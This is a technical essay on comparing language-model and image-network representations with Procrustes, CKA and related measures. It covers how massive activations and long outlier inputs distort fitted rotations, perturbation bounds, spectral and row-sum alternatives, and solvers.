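In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (August 2026) reported an extreme example in language models. The study represented each word or phrase by the average of its token vectors. In the decoder-only models, which read text from left to right, almost any two words, even randomly chosen ones, had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 because a single token at the start dominated every average. The study excluded that token from then on.

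Cosine similarity is usually computed without centring, so adding the same huge vector to every average is enough to produce this result. Centring the data before computing a Procrustes score would remove whatever is constant but keep the part that varies with the number of tokens in each word.

The study also compared Qwen2-0.5B with the encoder of FLAN-T5, first with trained weights and then with random ones. The middle-layer results look alarming for both CKA and Procrustes.

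| Weights | Procrustes | Linear CKA | Shared nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.95 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.05–0.06 |
| Trained | 0.11–0.12 | 0.013–0.015 | 0.18–0.30 |

Cárdenas Piepereit blames a few very large dimensions that distort the trained models more than the untrained ones. That could explain the trained models' low scores. If only one model had the large direction and the two matched perfectly in all other directions, p would have to be about 0.99 to produce a Procrustes similarity of 0.11.

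The high scores of untrained networks probably come from the small sample, and a few extreme directions do not explain them. The comparison used 24 pairs of words or phrases, so at most 48 inputs, and the models have hundreds of units. In that many dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and about equally long, so any two random networks arrange the inputs in almost the same way. For two unrelated random matrices with 48 rows and 768 columns, CKA is about 0.94 and the Procrustes similarity is about 0.98.

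The low scores for the trained models may be partly right. A small network trained to translate Qwen2's activations into FLAN-T5's picked the correct match from 20 candidates only 5% of the time, which is chance. For the three pairs of decoder-only models, where CKA was between 0.16 and 0.42, the success rate was 45% to 50%. The nearest-neighbour score did not separate these two groups. Recomputing CKA and Procrustes without the largest directions would show how much of the low score those directions caused.

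### Could the large directions be the ones that matter?

A direction may have high variance because it is important to the network. In that case, weighting by variance is correct, and the influence of large directions is not the distortion we have treated it as so far. Kornblith and colleagues made a similar argument when they objected to whitening.

Harvey and colleagues give this view its best mathematical support. They proved that linear CKA measures how well their penalised decoders agree on average over random targets. Such decoders rely heavily on large directions because these need only small weights. If later layers work under a similar constraint, the large directions are the easiest for them to use.

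An average over targets can hide large differences between them, though. Harvey and colleagues also define the agreement for the best and the worst possible target. In the example with a CKA of 0.99, the two decoders agree perfectly on a target that follows the shared direction but not at all on one that lies in the unrelated half of the variance. A trained layer can also learn large weights for a low-variance direction that the task requires.

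The deletion experiment gives the objection some support. After Ding and colleagues removed 85% of BERT's components, the remaining 15% still gave 70% accuracy, which is two-thirds of the original advantage over guessing. Variance is a reasonable guide to usefulness in that experiment, at least across about a hundred directions. In Rudman and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-2 models, a single high-variance unit predicted the answers almost as well as the whole model.

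The evidence is much less favourable for the most extreme directions. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever the first principal component of a layer explained more than 20% of the variance. This removed the blocks of similar layers without reducing accuracy.

| Image network | Training data | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164 layers | CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 94.5% |
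| 38 layers, 10 times wider | CIFAR-10 | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| 56 layers | 6% of CIFAR-10 | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| 224 layers | CIFAR-100 | 74.0% | 75.2% |

Nguyen and colleagues warn that the penalty may have had other effects, so the small gains do not prove that the dominant direction was harmful. The gains do show that networks of this kind can work without it. The penalised networks also looked more alike across seeds, but removing a large mismatched direction would produce some of that increase in similarity even if nothing else had changed.

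In language models too, the units that dominate cosine similarity have much less influence on predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel also found that these units' values correlated strongly with token position and punctuation. When they rescaled every unit to the same mean and variance, cosine similarity agreed better with human judgements of word similarity, which suggests that the large units did not carry most of the meaning.

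Massive activations are a harder case because models do depend on them. Cárdenas Piepereit found that replacing the activation at the first position disrupted attention for the rest of the generated text. But their variation from text to text hardly matters, since Sun, Chen and colleagues could replace them with their averages without hurting performance. A Procrustes score that includes first tokens mostly measures the difference between those tokens and the rest, so two models can score highly because both produce massive activations at the start of a text.

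## Can extreme activations spoil the fitted rotation as well as the score?

The score can be misleading even when the fitted rotation is right. The score adds up the singular values of YᵀX, but the rotation, Q = UVᵀ, uses only the singular vectors. Extreme activations therefore damage the rotation only if they change those vectors.

### When a large direction does no harm

Suppose unit 1 has the same pattern of activations in two networks, uncorrelated with the other units. Units 2 and 3 hold the same information in both networks, but it is rotated by 53 degrees in Y. YᵀX could then have the rows (a, 0, 0), (0, 6, −8) and (0, 8, 6), which gives Q the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.6, −0.8) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). The number a grows with the square of unit 1's activations but does not appear in Q, so making unit 1 a thousand times larger in both networks would not change how the fit aligns the other two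 units.

If only one network has the large unit, a is zero and the alignment of units 2 and 3 stays the same. So in the earlier example where an unmatched direction lowered the similarity to 0.32, the fit matched the remaining unit perfectly.

Real networks can come close to this case. The principal components of a single network are uncorrelated, so the condition holds exactly if the largest component varies the same way in both networks. Two language models whose largest direction mainly separates first tokens from the rest should nearly satisfy it.

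### One long input

An extreme input does harm if it needs a different rotation from the other inputs. This is easiest to see with two units, if we allow only rotations and do not centre the data. Let θᵢ be the angle by which input i would have to turn to point the same way in both networks. The best single angle θ maximises

Σ ‖xᵢ‖ ‖yᵢ‖ cos(θ − θᵢ)

so each input pulls the fit towards its own angle with a weight equal to the product of its two lengths. An input that is 30 times longer than the others in both networks has 900 times their weight.

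If 99 inputs of length 1 need no rotation and one longer input, of length L, needs a rotation of 90 degrees, the fitted angle θ satisfies tan θ = L²/99.

| Length of the odd input | Fitted turn | Similarity, all 100 inputs | Similarity, the other 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5° | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 84° | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 89° | 0.99 | 0.01 |

As the odd input grows from length 10 to length 100, the score improves while the rotation gets worse for the other inputs. At length 100, the similarity is 0.99 even though the fit is wrong for 99 out of 100 inputs. Centring hardly helps. If the ordinary inputs point evenly in all directions, it changes the 84-degree turn by less than a tenth of a degree.

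Statisticians who compare shapes know this problem well. In *Robust Morphometric Analysis based on Landmarks. Applications*, García-Pérez and Cabrero-Ortega (2017) call the least-squares procedure "very sensitive to outliers". Squaring causes this sensitivity, since the row-sum norm would leave the fitted rotation at zero degrees when L is 30.

An extreme input does much less damage in a wide layer. Suppose 10,000 inputs of length 1 point evenly in all directions of a 512-unit layer, and we add one input of length 30 that again needs a 90-degree turn. The fit turns by about 88 degrees in the plane containing that input's two positions but stays the same in the other 510 directions. A single long input can determine only where one direction goes. This fixes the whole fit in a layer of two units, but in a transformer with thousands of units it may spoil only two directions. To do more damage,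 extreme inputs would have to point in many different directions and require a different rotation from the ordinary inputs in each of them.

### How far an error turns the fit

For smaller errors, a general formula gives how much each entry of Q changes. We choose coordinates in which YᵀX is the diagonal matrix Σ, so that the correct Q is the identity matrix I. An error P changes YᵀX to Σ + P and the fit to I + Φ, where Φ is small. For I + Φ to stay orthogonal, Φᵢⱼ must equal −Φⱼᵢ.

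At the best fit, the product QᵀYᵀX is always symmetric, because it equals VΣVᵀ. Applying this to the new matrices and ignoring products of two small terms gives

Pᵢⱼ − Φᵢⱼσⱼ = Pⱼᵢ + Φᵢⱼσᵢ

and therefore

**Φᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − Pⱼᵢ) / (σᵢ + σⱼ)**

Φᵢⱼ is the angle, in radians, by which the fit turns in the plane of directions i and j. The same error turns the fit a thousand times further where the two singular values sum to 1 than where they sum to 1,000.

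Choy (2026), in *Training Without Orthogonalization, Inference With SVD*, studied this dependence for networks that output three-dimensional rotations. For a 3 × 3 matrix, the three possible turns amplify errors by up to 2/(σ₁ + σ₂), 2/(σ₁ + σ₃) and 2/(σ₂ + σ₃), so the plane of the two weakest directions is the most fragile. (Choy's printed formula for Φᵢⱼ has the opposite sign, which does not affect these sizes.)

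A single weak direction alone cannot make the fit unstable, because a rotation always involves two directions. Two singular values that are close together make the individual columns of U and V unstable, but the changes cancel in UVᵀ. *Fast Differentiable SVD on GPU via Polar Decomposition* (2026) explains why. If several singular values are equal, rotating the matching columns of U and V together leaves the original matrix unchanged. Q would change only if one set rotated relative to the other, and the matrix does not determine that relative rotation when the singular values are zero.

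Fits that allow only rotations have an additional weakness when the determinant of YᵀX is negative. *An Analysis of SVD for Deep Rotation Estimation* (2020) shows that the smallest singular value then enters the formula with a minus sign. The fit can therefore be unstable when the two smallest singular values are nearly equal, even if both are large.

The sum σᵢ + σⱼ also determines what a wrong turn costs. Turning the fit by an angle φ in that plane raises the squared distance by

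2(σᵢ + σⱼ)(1 − cos φ)

The planes in which an error turns the fit furthest are therefore also those in which the distance gives the least warning.

### What the formal bounds guarantee

The formula for Φᵢⱼ is an approximation for small errors. Söderkvist (1993), in *Perturbation Analysis of the Orthogonal Procrustes Problem*, proved an exact worst-case result for fits that allow only rotations. It uses the two smallest singular values of the activation matrix Y itself, σₙ₋₁ and σₙ, rather than those of YᵀX. Let

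a = √(σₙ₋₁² + σₙ²)

and suppose the distance left after the original fit is at most γ, where γ is smaller than a. If Y changes by at most ε_Y, with ε_Y smaller than a, and X changes by at most ε_X, with ε_X smaller than a − γ, then to first order the largest possible change in Q is

√2 (ε_Y / a + ε_X / (a − γ))

All these sizes are Frobenius norms. The result also covers fits that allow reflections if the original solution is a rotation, σₙ is positive, γ and ε_Y are smaller than σₙ, and ε_X is smaller than σₙ − γ.

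In the worked example with four inputs, a is 10 and γ is about 6.3. An error of size 0.1 in X could therefore change Q by about 0.038, which is a turn of 1.6 degrees.

The largest singular value does not appear in this bound, so a huge direction that both networks share does not weaken the guarantee. But nearly all comparisons of real networks fail the condition on γ. The two weakest of n directions account for at most 2/n of the total squared activations, so a is at most √(2/n) times the norm of Y. For 768 units, the distance must be below about 5% of that norm. In Zhou and colleagues' language models, it was 79% to 93% of the target's norm.

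Another type of bound starts from the error in YᵀX and does not restrict the distance. In the terms of matrix theory, Q is the orthogonal polar factor of YᵀX. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Sharp Frobenius-Norm Perturbation Bounds for Subunitary and Positive Polar Factors*, give a 2002 result by Li and Sun and then improve on it. If an error E changes YᵀX without changing its rank, the Li–Sun bound is

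‖Q − Q̃‖ ≤ 2‖E‖ / (σᵣ + σ̃ᵣ)

where the tilde marks quantities after the error, and σᵣ and σ̃ᵣ are the smallest nonzero singular values of YᵀX before and after it. Xu and Zhang's sharper version uses all the singular values and is the best possible bound that depends only on them and on ‖E‖.

The equal-rank condition matters because, for a matrix of lower rank, this theory defines Q only on the directions that the data determine. Xu and Zhang note that Q must then jump by at least √k if the rank changes by k, however small the error is. Barrlund showed in *Perturbation bounds on the polar decomposition* (1990) that, for small errors in real matrices of full rank, we can replace the denominator by σₙ + σₙ₋₁ to a first approximation. His exact bound is slightly larger and requires the spectral norm of the error to be smaller than σₙ. It is much tighter than earlier bounds when only one direction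 is weak.

For invertible matrices, the inequality for the change in Q also holds in the spectral norm, according to a 1995 theorem quoted in *Complete Dictionary Learning via ℓ⁴-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group* (2019). It can fail for singular matrices, as Xu and Zhang show with a 3 × 3 example of rank 2.

Söderkvist compared his bound with one based on YᵀX and found his own much sharper when the largest singular value is far bigger than the smallest two. Forming YᵀX multiplies any error in one activation matrix by the other matrix, so the YᵀX bound must allow for the largest direction magnifying that error. A large value for that bound therefore does not prove that a large direction has harmed the fit.

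### A wrong rotation that the distance hardly notices

In this example, two networks have three directions each. In both, the squared activations sum to 105,000 along direction 1, 50 along direction 2 and 40 along direction 3. The networks agree perfectly on directions 2 and 3 and nearly perfectly on direction 1. YᵀX is diagonal, with entries 100,000, 50 and 40, and the correct rotation is the identity.

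If we now add one bad input whose activation vector has length 20 in both networks, pointing along direction 2 in Y and direction 3 in X, the entry in row 2, column 3 of YᵀX becomes 400. That is only 0.4% of the largest singular value. But the original singular values for directions 2 and 3 add up to 90, so the fitted rotation turns by arctan(400/90), or about 77°, in the plane of those two directions. This calculation ignores centring.

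| | Without the bad input | With the bad input |
|---|---|---|
| Turn in the plane of directions 2 and 3 | 0° | 77° |
| Procrustes distance | 100.0 | 100.8 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| Similarity of directions 2 and 3, original inputs only | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The distance rises by less than 1%, even though the two weaker directions no longer match. If the same input had pointed along direction 1 in X instead of direction 3, the fitted rotation would have turned by only 0.2 degrees.

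Direction 1, the large direction, kept the similarity high but did not cause the wrong rotation. If we remove it from both networks, the fit still turns by 77 degrees, but the similarity falls from 1 to 0.84 and we would notice that something had gone wrong.

The Li–Sun bound is too loose to be useful here because it allows Q to change by up to 17.8, while two orthogonal 3 × 3 matrices can differ by at most about 3.5. For a bad input of length 2, the bound is a useful 0.10, and the actual change is 0.06.

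### Low variance and weak agreement

A direction can have a small singular value in YᵀX because the activations along it are small or because they are barely correlated between the two networks. The source of the error determines which of these makes the fit unreliable.

With a limited sample of inputs, weak agreement is the bigger problem. Suppose two directions have equal variance, each has a correlation of c between the networks, and we fit the rotation on m independent inputs. If the activations are normally distributed, the typical error in the angle is about

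√((1 − c²) / 2m) / c

The variance cancels, because directions with small activations also produce small sampling errors. For 5,000 inputs, the error in each plane is about 1 degree if c is 0.5 and 6 degrees if c is 0.1. These errors add up over many planes, so with 512 such directions, a vector along one of them is about 22 degrees off if c is 0.5. If c is 0.1, the fit doesn't recover the direction at all.

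Low variance matters more for errors that do not shrink with the activations, such as a bad input or rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error in an SVD is roughly a ten-millionth of the largest singular value. Because YᵀX multiplies activations together, a direction whose activations are about 3,000 times smaller than the largest may be lost to rounding.

Fitting on too few inputs leaves part of Q undetermined. If a layer has 768 units and we fit on 500 centred inputs, at least 269 singular values are zero. The software fills in the corresponding part of Q arbitrarily, so that part can look random.

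### Moving probes, features and steering vectors

Errors in weak directions matter because networks keep useful information there. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that one direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. Their sparse autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

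The variance outside the largest direction clearly affects predictions. In four models, Delisle and Tan took the 50 features whose removal raised the loss most and removed only the part of each feature's contribution outside the largest direction. The average increase in loss was 88% to 100% of the average increase from removing the whole feature.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) makes a similar argument about GPT-2, where two of 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance after the third block. Keeping only eight dimensions preserved about 95% of the variance but raised perplexity to 3,441, making the model useless.

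We move a steering vector v from Y's network to X's by multiplying it by Q. A rotation preserves length, so the part of v in poorly determined directions keeps its full length but may point the wrong way. In the three-direction example, a steering vector along direction 2 would, once rotated, have a cosine of only 0.22 with the correct direction.

Linear decoders, or probes, have the same problem as steering vectors, and they are also sensitive to tiny rotations towards the largest direction. Suppose a probe reads direction 2 and the fit tilts it towards direction 1 by 0.2 degrees. Activations along direction 1 are typically about 45 times larger than those along direction 2, so the tilt adds a signal nearly a fifth as large as the one the probe should read. The same tilt would leave a steering vector practically unaffected.

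Even so, rotations often carry vectors between models quite well. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) assigned each word the residual-stream vector that most increases the model's tendency to produce it. They fitted a rotation between language models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. The rotated vectors had 92% of the steering effect of vectors mapped by an unrestricted linear map. In another test, they took the "elephant" vector minus the "dog" vector from a text-only Llama model and rotated it into a model that also processes images. Adding the rotated vector to the image activations for a photo of a dog made the second model answer "elephant".

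*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) compared steering vectors transferred to a target model with ones built directly in that model. Procrustes was the best transfer method tested, but its vectors scored on average 5.6 points lower than the target model's own on a measure of steering success.

These results show that the problem does not always occur, but they do not measure the weakest directions separately. Murphy and Brostow also fitted their rotation on word vectors rather than activations. Each word contributed one vector of the kind they wanted to move, so no first-token activation could dominate the fit, as one could if the rotation were fitted on raw activations.

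Weak directions may have caused trouble for McCann's dictionary features. After rotation, only 15% to 51% of the features had a correlation above 0.5 between training runs, depending on the layer. Reconstruction was worst before the first block, where the activations occupied very few directions. We would expect both findings if the fit had placed the strong directions correctly and many weak ones badly. To test this, someone could sort the features by the singular values of the directions they use and check whether those using the weakest directions transfer worst.

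Some methods fit the rotation only where the data are informative. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy*, compare how a single network represents neighbouring inputs. They put all directions on a similar scale, then fit the rotation within a few dozen leading directions and leave the others unrotated. This is a sensible default within one network because both sets of activations already use the same coordinates. Two separately trained networks don't share coordinates, so we don't know how to map a vector's component in the directions the data leave undetermined from one network to the other.

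## What do spectral and robust norms measure, and when do they pick a different rotation?

A single long input can spoil the Frobenius fit because the fit squares that input's error. We could instead minimise a different norm of X − YQ, which may be less or more sensitive to outliers than the Frobenius norm.

Choosing a norm is like choosing an average for a list of numbers. The Frobenius norm behaves like the mean, which minimises the sum of squared distances to the numbers. The row-sum norm behaves like the median, which minimises the sum of unsquared distances. Minimising the row-sum norm can therefore leave a few inputs badly fitted if that improves the fit for the rest. The maximum-row norm depends only on the worst-fitted input, so it behaves like the midpoint between the smallest and largest numbers, which minimises the largest distance.

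The spectral norm measures mismatch by direction rather than by input. It is the largest value of ‖(X − YQ)u‖ over all unit vectors u, which is the total mismatch along the worst direction. Errors in other directions don't affect the norm as long as they stay below that maximum.

### One unmatched direction

In an earlier example with four inputs, X had a large unit that Y lacked, and both networks had an identical second unit. The Frobenius fit matches the second unit and leaves an error of length 6 in the large one, so the residual is 6 by both the Frobenius and the spectral norm. Turning Y by 180 degrees reverses the sign of its second unit and adds an error of length 4 there. The Frobenius norm rises to 7.2, but the spectral norm stays at 6. No rotation gives a lower spectral norm, so both fits are optimal by that norm, even though one reverses the only unit the networks share.

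The same thing can happen in wider layers. If one direction has an unavoidable error of 100, the spectral norm is 100 whether the errors in the other directions are 0 or 99. In the squared Frobenius norm, that direction adds a constant, so reducing the errors in the other directions still lowers the total.

Fulová and Trnovská (2023), in *Solving constrained Procrustes problems*, nevertheless describe the spectral norm as robust to outliers. Jasa and colleagues suggest more cautiously that it resists noise because it depends only on the largest singular value. This makes sense for small errors scattered over many directions, which have little effect on the spectral norm. But a single extreme mismatch has even more influence on the spectral norm than on the Frobenius norm.

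### One long input under four norms

The earlier example with 100 inputs shows how a long row affects each norm. The layer has two units, 99 inputs of length 1 need no rotation, and one input of length L needs a rotation of 90 degrees. We allow only rotations, do not centre the data, and assume that the 99 inputs point evenly in all directions. The table gives the rotation that minimises each norm.

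| Length of the odd input | Frobenius | Spectral | Maximum-row | Row-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5° | 10° | 68° | 0° |
| 10 | 45° | 64° | 82° | 0° |
| 30 | 84° | 87° | 87° | 0° |
| 100 | 89° | 90° | 89° | 90° |

The odd input influences the best rotation more under the spectral norm than under the Frobenius norm. The ordinary inputs' squared error is split equally between two directions, while the odd input's error is all in one. The spectral norm measures only the worst direction, which contains half of the ordinary error, so the best rotation satisfies tan θ = 2L²/99 instead of the Frobenius norm's tan θ = L²/99. The odd input has even more influence under the maximum-row norm, because 99 inputs with the same error count no more than one.

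The row-sum norm gives the right answer for lengths 3, 10 and 30. After a turn of θ, each ordinary input is 2 sin(θ/2) from its target and the odd input is 2L sin(45° − θ/2) from its own, so the sum is

198 sin(θ/2) + 2L sin(45° − θ/2)

This curve arches between 0 and 90 degrees, so its lowest point is at one end. The sum is 1.41L at 0 degrees and 1.41 × 99 at 90 degrees. The fit stays at exactly 0 degrees until L passes 99, then jumps to 90.

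Under the row-sum norm, an input's influence grows with its length L, rather than with L² as under the Frobenius norm. In a two-unit layer, an input 150 times as long as the others, like the first token in LLaMA2-7B, would outweigh up to 149 ordinary inputs under the row-sum norm, compared with about 22,500 under the Frobenius norm.

### When the ordinary inputs do not match either

In that example, the odd input had no effect on the rotation picked by the row-sum norm because the ordinary inputs matched perfectly. If an ordinary input has no error, a slight turn creates one in proportion to the angle. If it already has an error, a slight turn usually moves it almost at right angles to that error, which barely changes the error's length. Turning to fit the odd input then adds much less to the ordinary inputs' total error.

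We can estimate the effect for the earlier layer with 512 units and 10,000 ordinary inputs of length 1, where one odd input again needs a 90-degree turn. If the ordinary inputs match perfectly, the row-sum fit does not turn until the odd input is about 550 times longer than the others. The fit turns much sooner if each ordinary input has an error of 0.8 in a random direction, which is similar in size to the relative error that Zhou and colleagues found between language models. An odd input of length 10 then turns the row-sum fit by about 14 degrees in its plane and the Frobenius fit by about 75. At length 30, the turns are about 61 and 88 degrees.

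For networks that match only roughly, the row-sum norm is better than the Frobenius norm but does not give full protection. Very long inputs would still need separate treatment.

### Why not sum over units?

Adding up the lengths of the residual's columns instead of its rows would tie the result to one network's axes. We might otherwise prefer columns, since outliers in neural networks are often units. Suppose the residual has a single nonzero column of length 10. If we rotate X's coordinates by 45 degrees in the plane of that unit and another, and adjust Q to match, the same error fills two columns of length 7.1 each. The column sum rises from 10 to 14.1, although the relation between the networks has not changed. *On the Rotational Invariant L₁-Norm PCA* (2019) points out the same problem with adding up the absolute values of a vector's entries, since rotation generally changes that total.

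The row-sum and maximum-row norms avoid this problem because rotation preserves row lengths, but they depend on which inputs we choose. Cape (2020), in *A Note on the Orthogonal Procrustes Problem and Norm-Dependent Optimality*, notes that mixing the rows with one another can change the maximum-row norm. That is harmless when both networks process the same list of inputs, since we have no reason to mix the rows.

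### A case where the norm makes no difference

The Frobenius, spectral and nuclear norms do not change if we rotate a matrix's rows or its columns. Such norms are called orthogonally invariant, and they depend only on the singular values. The Schatten norms are a standard family of them, computed by raising each singular value to a power p, adding the results and taking the p-th root. Setting p to 1 gives the nuclear norm and 2 gives the Frobenius norm, while the spectral norm is the limit as p grows. Watson (1994), in *The solution of orthogonal Procrustes problems*, studied the Procrustes problem for a family of orthogonally invariant norms that includes the Frobenius norm.

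The Frobenius rotation is an optimum for all these norms if X and Y each have mutually perpendicular columns of length 1 (XᵀX = YᵀY = I). Whitening gives centred activations this property, up to an overall scale.

To prove this, let D = X − YQ be the residual and M = YᵀX. Multiplying out gives

DᵀD = 2I − (QᵀM + MᵀQ) = 2(I − S)

where S is the symmetric part of QᵀM, the average of that matrix and its transpose. The eigenvalues of DᵀD are the squared singular values of the residual, so we want the eigenvalues of S to be as large as possible.

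The Fan–Hoffman inequality, from 1955, limits how large they can be. It states that the i-th largest eigenvalue of a matrix's symmetric part is never larger than the matrix's i-th largest singular value. For any vector u of length 1,

uᵀSu = uᵀQᵀMu ≤ ‖Mu‖

The left-hand side has a minimum over the unit vectors in each i-dimensional subspace, and the i-th eigenvalue of S is the largest of these minimums. The i-th singular value of M, written σᵢ, is the largest of the corresponding minimums for the right-hand side, so it is at least as large as the i-th eigenvalue of S.

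It follows that the squared singular values of the residual, from smallest to largest, are at least 2 − 2σ₁, 2 − 2σ₂ and so on. If M = UΣVᵀ, the Frobenius rotation is Q = UVᵀ. Then QᵀM = VΣVᵀ, which is symmetric and has eigenvalues σ₁, σ₂ and so on, so every singular value of the residual reaches its lower limit. An orthogonally invariant norm cannot fall when the singular values rise, so no other rotation gives a smaller norm.

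Cape gives a formula for the largest of these singular values. For matrices with such columns, the spectral norm of the residual at the Frobenius rotation is

√(2 − 2σₙ)

where σₙ is the smallest singular value of YᵀX. It is also the cosine of the largest angle between the two subspaces that the columns span. If that angle is 60 degrees, σₙ is 0.5 and the residual is 1. The proof above shows that no rotation can do better. Cape, Tang and Priebe had shown in *The two-to-infinity norm and singular subspace geometry* that the Frobenius rotation comes close to the spectral optimum for these matrices, but in fact it attains it.

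### Where the norms can disagree

The proof also works if one network has more variance than the other, as long as each network's variance is the same in every direction. Two orthogonally invariant norms can therefore disagree about the best rotation only if variance differs between directions in at least one network. Whitening both networks would remove the disagreement, but it would also remove all information about how much variance each direction had.

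The Frobenius rotation can also be optimal for the spectral norm when variances are unequal. By Weyl's inequality, the spectral norm of X − YQ is at least the largest difference between corresponding singular values of X and Y. In the worked example used to introduce the Procrustes fit, X has 98% of its variance in one direction. Its singular values are 9.90 and 1.41, while those of Y are both 7.07, so the largest difference is 5.66. The Frobenius rotation leaves errors of length 2.83 and 5.66, which makes it optimal for the spectral norm as well.

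The Frobenius and spectral norms do give different rotations in the long-input example. At L = 10, the Frobenius fit rotates by 45 degrees and the spectral fit by 64. The nuclear norm adds up the singular values without squaring them, but this doesn't reliably protect the fit from a single bad direction. The nuclear fit rotates by 0 degrees at L = 3 but by about 84 degrees at L = 30, much like the Frobenius fit.

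The theorem does not cover the row-sum or maximum-row norm. Minimizing either one can give a different rotation even for whitened data, as Cape found for the maximum-row norm. Cape generated four random pairs of 4 × 2 matrices with perpendicular columns of length 1 and found the best orthogonal matrix for each norm numerically. I converted the differences to degrees in the table below.

| Pair | Frobenius norm at its own optimum | Maximum-row norm at its own optimum | Angle between the two solutions |
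|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.83 | 0.44 | 12° |
| b | 1.41 | 0.94 | 56° |
| c | 1.41 | 0.90 | 48° |
| d | 0.84 | 0.63 | 37° |

These matrices were unrelated, so large differences are unsurprising. Cape notes that in some statistical models where one matrix is a slightly noisy version of the other, the extra error from using the Frobenius rotation becomes negligible as the matrices grow.

### How much can the plug-in solution lose?

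The plug-in solution evaluates another norm at the Frobenius-optimal rotation. Since this is just one of the possible rotations, the value can't be lower than that norm's minimum over all rotations. For the spectral norm, we can also bound how far above the minimum it is.

Let Q_F be the Frobenius rotation, Q_S the best rotation for the spectral norm, and r the largest rank the residual can have. For any matrix of rank at most r, the Frobenius norm lies between the spectral norm and √r times the spectral norm. Therefore

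‖X − YQ_F‖₂ ≤ ‖X − YQ_F‖ ≤ ‖X − YQ_S‖ ≤ √r ‖X − YQ_S‖₂

where the subscript 2 marks the spectral norm. The middle step holds because Q_F minimises the Frobenius norm. With at least as many inputs as units, r is at most the number of units, so the plug-in value for a 512-unit layer is at most 22.6 times the optimum.

The same reasoning works for the row-sum and maximum-row norms, but the factor is the square root of the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs the factor is 100, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

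The actual loss can be far smaller than the 41% the bound allows. In the long-input example at L = 10, the spectral norm is 9.3 at the Frobenius rotation and 8.7 at the rotation that minimizes it. The plug-in value is only 7% too high, even though the two rotations differ by 18 degrees.

For a particular pair of networks, Weyl's inequality gives a quick way to check whether the plug-in value is close to the optimum. If the value is close to the largest difference between corresponding singular values, it must also be close to the optimum. Otherwise, the check is inconclusive.

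### Solving the row-sum problem by reweighting

None of the alternative norms has a general formula like Q = UVᵀ. For the row-sum norm, however, a series of ordinary Procrustes fits can do the job:

1. Start from the Frobenius rotation Q.
2. Measure each input's remaining error, rᵢ = ‖xᵢ − yᵢQ‖, where xᵢ and yᵢ are its rows in X and Y.
3. Give the input a weight of wᵢ = 1/rᵢ, or 1/ε if rᵢ is below a small floor ε.
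4. Add up wᵢyᵢᵀxᵢ over all inputs. This gives a weighted version of YᵀX, whose SVD gives the new Q = UVᵀ.
5. Go back to step 2 until Q stops changing.

Each round lowers the sum of errors or leaves it unchanged. If s is an input's current error and r its error after the next fit, then

r ≤ (r²/s + s) / 2

because (r − s)² cannot be negative. Adding up the right-hand sides gives an upper limit on the new row-sum norm, and this limit equals the current norm if Q stays the same. Step 4 finds the Q that makes the limit as small as possible, so the norm cannot rise. With the floor ε, the guarantee applies to a slightly smoothed norm that squares very small errors.

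In the long-input example with L = 30, the method starts at the Frobenius turn of 84 degrees, and the next five rounds give 75, 54, 24, 7 and 1.5 degrees. The odd input loses influence as its error grows, and the ordinary inputs gain influence as their errors shrink.

Reweighting can also get stuck at a local minimum. For L = 80, the best rotation is still 0 degrees, but reweighting starts from the Frobenius fit at 89 degrees and moves to 90. Both 0 and 90 degrees are local minima, and a method that only goes downhill cannot cross from one to the other. In this example, starting from the Frobenius rotation gives the wrong answer once L reaches about 71, although the row-sum norm is smallest at the correct rotation for L up to 99. Trying several starting rotations would reduce the risk.

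Verboon and Heiser (1992), in *Resistant orthogonal procrustes analysis*, introduced reweighting for Procrustes fits with outliers. *An improved majorization algorithm for robust Procrustes analysis* describes a later variant. In simulations, it was faster than a 1997 method by Kiers and almost always found better solutions. Each round of the basic scheme takes about as much computation as one ordinary fit, so the scheme remains practical for layers with hundreds of units.

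### General-purpose solvers

Other methods search the orthogonal matrices directly. An n × n rotation has n(n − 1)/2 free parameters, one for each pair of axes, so there are 105 parameters for 15 units and 130,816 for 512.

Jasa and colleagues used direct search, which needs only the value of the norm. At each step it tries small turns in a set of directions and their opposites, and accepts the first that lowers the norm. The steps get longer after a success and shorter after a failure. With 512 units, a failed step could require 261,632 trials. Each trial multiplies Y by a new Q, which takes about 2.6 billion operations for 10,000 inputs, so a failed step could take nearly 700 trillion operations.

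Baran and Bergmann (2026), in *A modified Riemannian Levenberg-Marquardt Algorithm for robust or constraint optimization on manifolds*, compared direct search with their derivative-based method, which repeatedly approximates the effect of a small rotation by a linear function and solves for the best rotation. They tested both on the row-sum problem in 3 to 15 dimensions, using a smoothed version of the norm for their method. Their method always finished within 0.322 seconds. Direct search took about 32 seconds in 15 dimensions, and in nine or more dimensions it reached its limit of 20,000 steps without converging.

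Bergmann, Herzog and Jasa tested larger spectral problems in *The Riemannian Convex Bundle Method* (2024). The spectral norm is hard to minimize because reducing the error in the worst direction can make another direction the worst. A simple downhill method then zigzags between them. Bundle methods store the slopes from several recent steps and use them all to compute the next rotation.

They aligned two random matrices with 1,000 rows and 250 columns, which gives 31,125 free parameters, and started every solver from the Frobenius rotation.

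| Solver | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal bundle method | 31 | 5.8 seconds |
| Convex bundle method | 99 | 102 seconds |
| Subgradient method (simple downhill steps) | 5,000 | 403 seconds |

All three solvers reached the same value to eight decimal places. The spectral problem is therefore manageable at widths of a few hundred units. But the solvers shared a starting point, so their agreement is limited evidence that they found the best rotation. The convergence proof for the convex bundle method does not cover this problem, because the spectral norm is not convex along paths of rotations.

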